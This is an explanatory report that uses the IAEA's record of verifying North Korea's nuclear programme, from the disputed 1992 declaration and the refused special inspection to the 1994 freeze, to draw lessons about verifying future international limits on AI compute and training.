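# Lessons from nuclear verification with North Korea for compute and AI agreements

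## What has to be checked in a nuclear deal and in an AI deal?

Nuclear verification means checking, from outside, whether a state is keeping its promises about nuclear material and facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, does most of this checking, and in most countries it is routine. North Korea is the best-known exception. Since 1985 it has joined a treaty, signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA and made a series of political deals with its neighbours and the United States, all of which broke down. It exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006, and no inspector has worked there since April 2009.

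North Korea's history with nuclear verification has recently become relevant to AI, because researchers, AI companies and some governments are discussing international limits on the most capable AI systems. Such limits would achieve little if nobody could tell whether a signatory was observing them. North Korea is one of the best-documented cases of a state that accepted checks and then resisted them, but few published works compare it with AI at any length, so most of the parallels are inferences.

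### Two routes to a bomb

A bomb needs only a small amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. For planning purposes, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one weapon.

While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The operator then removes the used fuel, dissolves it and separates the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), took this route first. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the country began building a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1979 and had it running by 1986. Around 1987 it started building a large reprocessing plant, called the Radiochemical Laboratory, in the same complex.

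Enrichment needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium in gas form, with each machine enriching the gas a little before passing it to the next. Enrichment is harder for inspectors to detect than plutonium production. A working reactor gives off steam and warm water that satellites can pick up, and reprocessing leaves waste that a laboratory can still analyse years later. A centrifuge hall draws modest power and looks from the air much like any other industrial building. When the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korean officials had acknowledged an enrichment programme, every facility that inspectors were watching in the country was part of the plutonium route.

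### What safeguards establish

Safeguards are the IAEA's methods for checking that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The state first submits a declaration listing its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare it with what they find on site. They count and weigh material, seal containers and equipment, install cameras that record between visits, and take samples for analysis elsewhere. These measures don't physically prevent diversion, since anyone with cutters can break a seal. They give other governments a warning, hopefully an early one, and those governments decide how to respond.

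A declaration has to pass two separate tests, and the difference between them matters throughout the North Korean case. It must be correct, meaning that what the state has listed is accurate, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. If a government declares 100 grams of plutonium and inspectors find exactly 100 grams, the declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the government has another ten kilograms hidden in a tunnel. Weighing the plutonium at the declared site can't rule that out, though the site may hold clues, such as waste that does not match the declared plutonium or a reactor that has run for longer than its logbook shows. To follow up these clues, inspectors need operating records and sometimes access to places that the state never listed.

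In 1993, the IAEA demanded what its rules call a special inspection, and North Korea refused. Ten years later, the IAEA concluded that it had "never been able to verify the completeness and correctness" of the country's first declaration.

### The North Korean arrangements

Most of the dates come from the same fact sheet and a running IAEA chronology. The Six-Party talks, which produced the agreements of 2005 to 2008, brought together the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia.

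| Date | Arrangement or event | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 1985 | North Korea joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | It announces withdrawal in March 1993, suspends the step in June, and announces withdrawal again in January 2003 |
| 10 April 1992 | Safeguards agreement with the IAEA enters into force | The IAEA's Board finds North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 |
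| 21 October 1994 | Agreed Framework: a freeze at named facilities in return for power reactors and fuel oil | North Korea ends the freeze and expels inspectors in December 2002 |
| 2005 to 2008 | Six-Party agreements: North Korea promises to give up its programme and begins disabling Yongbyon | Talks stall in December 2008 over how to verify |
| 15–16 April 2009 | Inspectors take off their seals, switch off their cameras and leave | No inspectors since |
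| 29 February 2012 | North Korea promises a pause in tests and in enrichment at Yongbyon, and the return of the IAEA; the United States promises food aid | The deal collapses after a rocket launch in April 2012 |
| 12 June 2018 | Singapore summit: Kim Jong Un commits to work towards complete denuclearization | The joint statement contains no inspection terms |
| 27–28 February 2019 | Hanoi summit | The two leaders leave without an agreement |

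The IAEA's reach on paper was greatest in 1992, when its safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in North Korea. The Agreed Framework let it monitor a freeze at five facilities, which the agency regarded as a subset of what the safeguards agreement already entitled it to do. By September 2015, its director general was telling member states that the agency could do no verification in North Korea and knew little about the programme. In June 2018, days before the Singapore summit, he offered to send inspectors back if a political agreement allowed it, but no such agreement followed.

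### What an AI agreement might limit

The AI systems at issue are models produced by training runs, in which a developer processes a very large amount of data on thousands of specialised chips, linked together in a data center, for weeks or months. Compute is the processing power this takes, measured in operations. Chips of the same kind then run the finished model for its users.

An agreement could set limits at several points in that chain. States could cap the number of advanced chips that each of them holds, or the size of their data centers. They could ban training runs above a compute threshold, or require notice of them. Or they could restrict only how people use models, for instance by keeping them out of decisions to launch a strike. Limits on chips and data centers are the easiest to check because these are physical objects. A training run is harder to check because it happens inside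 a building and mainly leaves behind a file, which its owner can copy or delete. Limits on use are the hardest to check, because the same model on the same chips can switch from planning delivery routes to planning air raids without any change that an outsider could see.

Most proposals therefore start with compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent UN policy, gives the usual argument. Techniques for looking inside a model cannot yet prove to another party what it contains, but compute is easier to check. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and by the Board's account the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physically conspicuous. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but suppliers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them and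 measure what they do. Chip production also involves few companies, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

Nuclear safeguards rest on similar reasoning, though the Board does not make the comparison. The physics of the bomb became known long ago, so controls focus on nuclear material, which is scarce and which inspectors can weigh.

The Board also sketches a reporting system. A developer would notify its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for that notice before letting the work begin. This would amount to a declaration, and like any declaration it could leave out undeclared facilities. A chip-rental company can check its own customers, but it can't detect a cluster that somebody has built privately without reporting it. The Board also points out that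 developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. Hardware that reports on its own activity might help, but expert estimates of what that would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

The case for compute thresholds weakened in the first week of December 2026. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses that number as its threshold. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on compute verification, because they depend on any cluster able to produce a dangerous model being large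 enough to monitor. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Both points seem fair. Negotiators could set a lower threshold, but there would then be more data centers to monitor, and the smaller ones would be harder to spot.

One alternative is to limit something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and hold at each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. It doesn't reflect what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems or write code. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.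 An agreement between states would face the further difficulty that the developer reports the loss figure, and satellites cannot observe it as they can a data center.

### AI diplomacy in December 2026

Governments have agreed to much less than these proposals call for. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China both confirmed that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. It was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

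Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi's calls for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). So the most prominent AI commitment between the two powers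 concerns how models are used, which is about the hardest thing to check, and only the US has described it as a military agreement.

Chips are different because the United States restricts their export without needing China's consent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that Chinese buyers could get under licence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again to cover overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. But these controls do not give anyone the right to inspect a Chinese data center, and they may become less effective over time. Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. He thought it was many years behind, but success would undo much of the Board's argument about a handful of suppliers.

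Some of the pressure for more comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause, but they want the option of one. They say they lack it because any company or country that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Those tools would presumably include verification, since a country that cannot tell whether its rival has slowed down has little reason to do so itself.

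Anthropic's chief executive takes a similar position on China in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He supports coordinating with Beijing on safety but wants to keep the export controls, and he considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. This is a kind of inspection, but the company invited it and can presumably end it.

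As far as the public record shows, no state has accepted foreign inspection of its compute. The published accounts of the September and November meetings contain no verification terms, and there is no declaration to test yet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Three failures to trace

If states reach an agreement that includes inspections, the North Korean record suggests what problems to expect, the most obvious being refused access. The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to be connected with nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. A government could also refuse access to a data center it had openly declared, and its reason might be defensible, since the building could hold military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

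Undeclared facilities are a harder problem, because inspectors do not know to ask for access and the state never has to refuse it. The 1994 freeze covered reactors, fuel and reprocessing at named sites, but not the enrichment programme. The AI counterpart would be chips that a state never listed, in a building that nobody had reported.

Disputes over sequencing are about who has to move first. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea had to come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement before key parts of its new power reactors could be delivered. The first reactor was supposed to be finished in 2003, but by 2002 the first of those parts were scheduled to arrive in mid-2005, so each side could point to something the other had not done. An AI agreement that traded chip exports for inspections would also need to set the order of steps. The three failures also make one another worse.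 Suspicion of an undeclared site leads to a demand for access, a refusal leads the other side to withhold what it promised, and the inspected state then has a reason to stop cooperating altogether.

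## What was wrong with North Korea's 1992 declaration, and why was it never settled?

On 4 May 1992, less than four weeks after its safeguards agreement took effect, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration, called the initial report. Parts of it were more open than the agency had reason to expect. Until then, the IAEA had officially known of only one small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997). North Korea now also listed the reactor it had built at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction, a fuel plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory.

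The dispute was over plutonium. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel at the Radiochemical Laboratory only once, in the spring of 1990, using damaged rods from the small Yongbyon reactor. Accounts usually put the plutonium at about 90 grams, but Lewis's *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* gives the declared figures as 62 grams recovered out of about 90 formed in 86 broken rods. Either amount is about one per cent of what the IAEA estimates a bomb requires.

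Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, toured the laboratory that May. His hosts told him that they had separated a few grams of plutonium in an experiment in the 1970s and then built this plant without first building a pilot plant. That was an odd way to develop a difficult industrial process. But Blix judged that the building was about 80 per cent complete and had only 40 per cent of its equipment, so the claim that it had done a single small trial run was not absurd.

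### How the samples contradicted the story

Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and the waste, and wipes from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle purified plutonium. The plant's staff had not prepared for the sampling and had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste. The samples went to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and to partner laboratories in Europe and the United States. By July 1992 the results had begun to conflict with the declaration, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the main record of the case.

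One set of results concerned isotopes, the forms of an element that differ in weight. Plutonium first forms in a reactor as plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in, some of those atoms absorb more neutrons and become plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241, so the mixture reflects how heavily the fuel was irradiated. Reprocessing doesn't change the mixture, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. It also leaves a little plutonium in the waste. If a plant has processed one batch of fuel once, the plutonium in the product and in the waste should therefore have the same mixture of isotopes.

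At Yongbyon, the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared product, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), a detailed account by the head of a Washington research institute. The obvious explanation was that the plant had also processed other fuel. The IAEA also calculated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea said, which implied more plutonium.

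The other method dates the separation. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium that has built up, which sets the clock to zero. After that, each plutonium-241 atom that decays leaves an americium atom behind, and americium-241 lasts for centuries, so hardly any of it disappears in the meantime. A laboratory can add the americium to the plutonium-241 that remains, which gives the starting amount, and then work out how much has decayed. After *t* years, the decayed share is:

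1 − 2^(−*t*/14.3)

About 4.7 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, 9.2 per cent within two and 13.5 per cent within three. In a sample from mid-1992, these figures would correspond to plutonium separated in mid-1991, mid-1990 and mid-1989. A single campaign in the spring of 1990 should have left only material in which about a tenth of the plutonium-241 had decayed. According to Albright, the IAEA's americium measurements on the glove-box wipes suggested distinct separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The agency's formal report refers only to the "characteristics" of the material, but in a general description of its laboratory methods the IAEA says that the ratio of americium to plutonium is of particular interest in glove-box samples.

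Dating alone would not have shown that there was more plutonium. Purifying a batch again resets its measured age, so three dates could in principle come from one batch. The isotopic mismatch is harder to explain without additional fuel.

North Korea said the inconsistencies arose because waste from the 1970s experiment had got into the newer waste, and because the IAEA had not allowed properly for differences in irradiation between fuel rods. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought a few of the inconsistencies might disappear if they accepted North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor. But old waste in a tank does not explain what inspectors found in the glove boxes, and North Korea produced few operating records to support its account.

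North Korea had probably not expected such close analysis, as Albright said in a later talk (Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*). He added that traditional safeguards might have missed the discrepancies. The IAEA had recently been heavily criticised for failing to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme and was using stronger methods.

### Grams or kilograms

Blix told the UN Security Council in April 1993 that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There ought to be other plutonium that matched the waste and other waste that matched the plutonium, but North Korea had shown the inspectors neither.

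He also acknowledged that the analysis could not establish whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Isotopic comparison and americium dating both measure ratios, and a ratio is the same in a speck as in a kilogram. A wipe from a cabinet wall can therefore show that a declaration is wrong without showing how much plutonium it left out.

According to Albright, the inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the Soviet-supplied research reactor than it had admitted, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. Or it might have taken additional rods out of the larger Yongbyon reactor and separated several kilograms, which would have been enough.

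Waste offered a way to tell these apart, because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Council that reprocessing leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram of plutonium. The declared 90 grams would correspond to only 18 cubic metres. Eight kilograms, the amount the IAEA calls a significant quantity, would leave 1,600 cubic metres, roughly two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool, while the plutonium itself would take up about 0.4 litres as solid metal. Blix's figure is a rule of thumb, and the real volume presumably depends on how a plant operates, but the difference between 18 and 1,600 is so large that the comparison would hold even if his figure were well off. If inspectors could measure and sample all the waste, they could estimate how much fuel had gone through the plant.

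They never got that far, so the amount of plutonium had to be inferred. In 1994 Albright thought that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. US intelligence agencies put the total at enough for one or possibly two weapons. An important part of their case was that the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough for the operators to replace some or all of the fuel. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with that judgement.

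In 2008 North Korea handed over reactor records that supported its original account. Lewis quotes Albright, who by then had changed his emphasis, as saying that the records were consistent with that account and would be very difficult to forge. Lewis still saw good reasons for suspicion, including the number of discrepancies, but no proof that the country had enough plutonium for a bomb before 2002. That seems right, because the sample results are good evidence that the declaration was wrong, but the estimates of how much plutonium North Korea had also depend on what happened during a shutdown that no inspector saw.

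### Two places to look for waste

The waste that might have settled the question seemed to be at two sites in the Yongbyon complex, neither of which was in North Korea's initial report. One was a building about 50 metres long, behind a low ridge roughly 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. The other was an outdoor site across the road from North Korea's declared waste store. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) calls them Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

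The IAEA got into the building once. After Blix's visit in May 1992, North Korea had invited agency officials to see any site they liked, declared or not, and inspectors took up the offer in September. According to Albright's talk, their escorts drove them to a coal plant on a Friday and told them they could not visit the site they had asked to see. The North Koreans relented on the Monday, but the inspectors had to leave their equipment at a checkpoint, and a senior officer accompanied them. They saw what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment in it, and noticed that somebody had recently pushed earth up around the outside. The inspectors later disagreed about whether the building had anything to do with nuclear waste.

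The IAEA's dates fit this account, since 11 and 14 September 1992 were a Friday and a Monday. Its officials decided that the place they saw on the 11th, presumably the coal plant, had no nuclear purpose, and the agency stopped pursuing it.

Satellite photographs then changed the agency's view of the building. Photographs taken during construction showed two storeys. North Korea had since banked earth against the lower storey and landscaped the ground, turning that storey into a hidden basement. Blix said its layout strongly suggested waste storage. The photographs also showed two trenches, where pipes might run, between the building and the Radiochemical Laboratory. Albright dates the trenches to the winter of 1991–92, just before inspections began.

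The outdoor site had changed even more. Older images showed a concrete structure with round and square holes for solid and liquid waste, a pattern common at research reactors supplied by the Soviet Union. The IAEA knew the design from Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. By the autumn of 1992 North Korea was covering the structure with soil, and it had removed the access road and planted trees and shrubs. *North Korea's Nuclear Project Is Seen as Threat*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a US official as saying, "They say it's a military park." The declared waste store across the road was new and had hardly been used. No inspector has examined the buried structure, and satellite images from March 2023 showed new digging there.

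These photographs are strong evidence that North Korea hid something, but they do not show what it hid. Albright associates the outdoor site with the research reactor, so waste there might have supported the smaller estimate. The basement beside the Radiochemical Laboratory was probably the better place to look for evidence of kilograms of plutonium. At either site, inspectors needed to take samples, and visiting the ground floor again would have been of little use.

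### The special inspection that never happened

Blix first tried to get the samples without invoking his formal powers. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, he asked North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, to let officials return to the building and go below ground. He presented this as another visit under the open invitation, because he thought North Korea would find it easier to accept than a special inspection. The minister replied that it would not be "normal" to take samples on such a visit, but he did not rule it out. North Korea refused in January 1993, when it met a delegation of senior IAEA officials in Pyongyang. An inspection team then spent nearly two weeks there discussing the inconsistencies and came back without a satisfactory explanation.

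On 9 February, Blix formally requested a special inspection. He asked for historical operating and waste records, and for access to both sites with the right to take samples.

The IAEA had carried out a special inspection before, but at the host government's request. In April 1992 Romania's new authorities asked for one after discovering that the former regime had done undeclared reprocessing research. The IAEA confirmed that the work had produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium, as Blix reported to the United Nations. According to Fischer, the IAEA had never tried to use its special inspection power at an undeclared location before the North Korean case.

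The safeguards agreement gave the IAEA the right to make such an inspection if the information from North Korea was "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. But another article required the two sides to consult first, and then allowed the agency access to additional places "in agreement with" North Korea. If they disagreed, the question could go to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to three arbitrators. In urgent cases, the Board could call on North Korea to act without waiting for arbitration.

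The Board chose that option on 25 February 1993. In closed session, it looked at the photographs and heard the laboratory results, then declared access to the two sites "essential and urgent". It adopted the resolution without a vote and asked Blix to report back within a month.

North Korea still controlled access to the sites. The IAEA's Board could call on it to open them and report it to the Security Council if it refused, but nothing in the agreement let inspectors enter without the state's cooperation. Inspectors needed visas and escorts, and North Korea could object to individual inspectors. The IAEA's legal right of access determined who was in breach, but it did not enable inspectors to take a sample from the basement.

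### North Korea's objections and the IAEA's replies

North Korea's main objection was that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. Its government said that inspecting them would mean opening one military site today and another tomorrow. Blix replied that the IAEA had no interest in non-nuclear military matters and only wanted to know what the space under the floor was for. He argued that a site could not be off limits simply because it was military when there was reason to think it held nuclear waste. He later added that military equipment in the building did not change this.

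In March he offered to discuss arrangements that would ease North Korea's security concerns, as long as they did not weaken the inspection or prevent sampling. He was offering managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. He repeated the offer in April, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). North Korea rejected the special inspection again and, as far as the published exchanges show, did not propose any limits that it could accept. If its only worry had been military secrets, it would probably have at least explored the offer.

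North Korea also objected that the IAEA was relying on intelligence from a third party, the United States, with which it was still technically at war. It called the information fabricated and said accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage. The IAEA answered that its doubts had started with its own samples and with what North Korea had told it. Having found a mismatch in the waste, it could not ignore information about two sites that might hold waste.

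This answer is convincing for the mismatch, because the laboratory results would have been the same without any photographs. It is less complete for the choice of sites, because the inspectors needed American images to know about the basement. Albright says in his talk that the United States had also told them where to go in September, although in his 1994 article he dates the intelligence after that visit. The IAEA had no satellites of its own, so it had to take such images partly on trust. But it could check them by visiting the sites, and in September it had dismissed one site after a visit. North Korea kept up the complaint, and in September 1993 it demanded that the IAEA apologise for acting on "false information from the third country", withdraw its resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account.

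North Korea made the related charge that the IAEA was biased. It complained that the agency pressed it while ignoring its demand for an inspection of American nuclear weapons in South Korea, and that Blix had shown the inconsistencies to other governments without North Korea's consent. Blix called the charge unfair. He pointed out that the Board had adopted its resolution without a vote, and said the agency only wanted clarity about North Korean activities covered by the agreement. The agreement also allowed him to give the Board confidential details where the work required it. He could not deal with the American weapons, which mattered a great deal to North Korea, because the agreement did not cover them.

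North Korea's last objection was to Team Spirit, the joint exercise of US and South Korean forces. The allies had suspended it before the inspections started and resumed it in March 1993. North Korea called it a rehearsal for nuclear war and declared a "state of semi-war" from 9 March. The next day it told the IAEA that it could not consider receiving inspectors in such conditions. Blix answered the same day that this did not suspend the safeguards agreement.

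The Team Spirit exercise probably mattered. Albright recalls that the North Koreans had been almost friendly to the inspectors and turned nearly hostile when the exercise resumed. But they had already refused in January to open the two sites. Blix acknowledged that the prospect of the exercise was raising tension even then, so it may have hardened the refusal. It does not explain why North Korea had buried a waste site the previous autumn.

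### Withdrawal and the finding of 1 April

On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT to defend its "supreme interests", the wording the treaty requires. It blamed Team Spirit and the Board's resolution. The treaty also requires three months' notice, so Blix replied that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then and that his request still stood. On 16 March, Choi wrote that North Korea could not receive any inspection teams, which ruled out ordinary inspections as well.

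Blix set a deadline of the end of the month. On 30 March Choi offered to consult on carrying out the agreement but said that the special inspection was not open for discussion. By September, in letters reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), he was arguing that the nuclear issue was political and military rather than technical, and that only talks with the United States could resolve it. From 1994 the IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea, the last in November 2001, without progress on the main questions.

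The Board met again on 31 March and 1 April 1993. It found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it was denying the access to information and places that the agreement required. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium, and it had no figure for how much might be missing. It called once more for access to the two sites and referred the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to comply.

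## What did the 1994 freeze verify, and why did it end?

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. For the next year it let inspectors do little more than maintain their seals and cameras. In May 1994, its engineers removed the fuel from the small Yongbyon reactor, and the IAEA lost perhaps its best chance to find out whether the country had made grams or kilograms of plutonium.

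North Korea said that the roughly 8,000 rods in the reactor were its first load of fuel. If so, the operators could not have replaced the whole load during the 1989 shutdown. The mixture of isotopes in the rods could have confirmed or refuted this. But fuel near the middle of a reactor absorbs neutrons faster than fuel at the edge, so inspectors needed to know where each rod had been. The IAEA proposed to choose a sample of rods and set them aside for later measurement. North Korea refused and unloaded the reactor hastily, according to the IAEA, which reported that the result was "irreversible".

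On 13 June North Korea withdrew from the IAEA. US officials considered bombing Yongbyon and reviewed options for sending more forces to South Korea (Aoki 2018, *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*). Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang that month reopened negotiations, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva.

### A schedule tied to a building site

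The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) reproduces the whole text, which is about a thousand words long. North Korea would freeze, and later dismantle, the reactors and plants it used to make plutonium. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a common type of power station that it considered harder to misuse for weapons. It would also arrange supplies of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was running.

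| When | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze five facilities and let the IAEA monitor them | |
| Within three months | Reduce barriers to trade | Reduce barriers to trade; start oil deliveries |
| When the reactor supply contract is signed | Accept ordinary inspections at facilities outside the freeze | Begin the reactor project |
| Until the first reactor is complete | Keep the freeze in place | Deliver oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
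| When a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete | Comply fully with the safeguards agreement | Deliver key nuclear components, but only after North Korea complies |
| When both reactors are complete (target: 2003) | Finish dismantling the old facilities | |

The two countries also agreed to open liaison offices in each other's capitals and move towards normal relations, with no dates attached.

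The most contested term let North Korea delay full compliance with its safeguards agreement. North Korea was already obliged to comply, including by answering the questions about its 1992 declaration, but the framework let it wait until the first reactor's containment structure, turbine building and other outbuildings were standing. US officials expected that in about 1999. Critics thought the delay rewarded North Korea for breaking a treaty. According to GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors, American officials would have preferred not to wait, but North Korea insisted on it. North Korea saw the delay as leverage to make Washington keep its promises. Washington had leverage too, because if North Korea refused inspection at that stage, it would have only the "empty shells" of two reactors.

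This was a sensible bargain between governments that didn't trust each other, since each held back what the other most wanted. Its weakness was that it set no dates between the first few months and 2003. The chief US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, had not wanted to commit to a delivery timetable. So the date of the inspections depended on a construction project with no contractor, no site and only a rough idea of who would pay.

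### Monitoring a deal the IAEA had not signed

The IAEA was not a party to the framework, though the freeze depended on its inspectors. On 4 November 1994 the UN Security Council asked it to monitor the freeze, and its Board agreed a week later. The Council called the freeze a "voluntary measure" that went beyond North Korea's treaty obligations, but noted that monitoring it came within the safeguards agreement (both points appear in IAEA extracts from the statement). North Korea argued that the safeguards agreement did not currently apply to the frozen facilities and that the inspectors were there only because of its deal with Washington. The dispute made little difference to the daily monitoring, but in December 2002 North Korea used this argument to justify sending the inspectors home.

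Inspectors toured the five facilities between 23 and 28 November 1994. They confirmed that the small reactor, the fuel plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory had shut down and that work on the two larger reactors had stopped. The IAEA then kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously.

Inspectors relied mainly on tamper-evident seals, which they fixed to equipment throughout the closed plants and checked often. Video cameras covered some areas. Where North Korea would not allow seals, inspectors could arrive with 20 to 60 minutes' notice, which left operators little time to stop a process and hide the signs of it. Inspectors photographed the two unfinished reactors at the start, then returned a few times a year to compare the buildings with the photographs. North Korea also had to give notice of maintenance work, and could move nuclear material or equipment only while inspectors watched or under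 other arrangements with the IAEA.

In 1998 GAO reported that the IAEA was confident that operations and construction at all five facilities had stopped. There is little reason to doubt this, because a running reactor or new construction is hard to hide from inspectors who live nearby and can visit at short notice. The United States could also watch by satellite.

Inspections at the smaller facilities outside the freeze resumed in March 1996, after the reactor supply contract was in place. They covered a research reactor, a fuel store and about 30 scattered locations with small amounts of nuclear material. North Korea let inspectors measure the material but not wipe surfaces for samples, although this was routine at similar facilities elsewhere. Wipes from the glove boxes had exposed the problems with its declaration in 1992, which may explain the refusal.

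### What the inspectors could not check

The used fuel from the small reactor lay in a storage pond at Yongbyon. It contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, according to GAO's *Implementation of the U.S./North Korean Agreed Framework on Nuclear Issues* (1997), or roughly three bombs' worth by the IAEA's planning figure. From April 1996 an American-funded team packed the rods into cans for storage, and the IAEA wanted to measure their plutonium during packing. North Korea allowed only a simpler test, which showed that each rod was used fuel and not a dummy. With seals and cameras on the pond, inspectors could tell that nobody had removed the fuel, but they had not independently measured how much plutonium it contained.

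At the Radiochemical Laboratory, inspectors had difficulty monitoring the mixer-settlers, machines that separate plutonium from uranium and waste by mixing liquids and letting them settle into layers. North Korea insisted on running them briefly every month and said openly that it wanted them in working order in case the framework collapsed. Inspectors watched these runs and made short-notice visits in between, but could not be sure that nobody switched the machines on at other times. The IAEA proposed sensors that would detect the vibration and magnetic signals of the motors. North Korea agreed to a demonstration in January 1996, and the agency expected to install the equipment in mid-1998.

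North Korea might have hidden graphite blocks for a reactor somewhere else. In a reactor of the Yongbyon type, these blocks surround the fuel and help sustain the chain reaction. One of the unfinished reactors had been due for completion in 1995, so most of its blocks should already have existed. North Korea said it had made only about half of them, and none for the largest reactor, because it had stopped production in July 1993, when it began discussing replacement reactors with the United States. That is plausible, but the IAEA could not rule out a hidden stock. In March 1999 the agency reported that important parts of the 50-megawatt reactor had been missing since its inspectors arrived in 1994 and could be used in another reactor, according to *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

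Inspectors also wanted regular visits to technical buildings around the frozen plants. North Korea said it had agreed to freeze only buildings directly related to its nuclear programme, and would consider the others case by case. US officials had no evidence that North Korea was misusing those other buildings, but they worried that it might later use the same argument to keep inspectors out of more important places.

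The fifth gap was at the laboratory's liquid waste tanks. The IAEA wanted to install instruments to record the liquid's level and density. Seals and cameras were not enough, because the tanks connected to a network of pipes that inspectors could not reach, and someone might pump waste out or dilute it without breaking a seal. North Korea said the valves were closed, but it refused the instruments and would not let the agency take samples.

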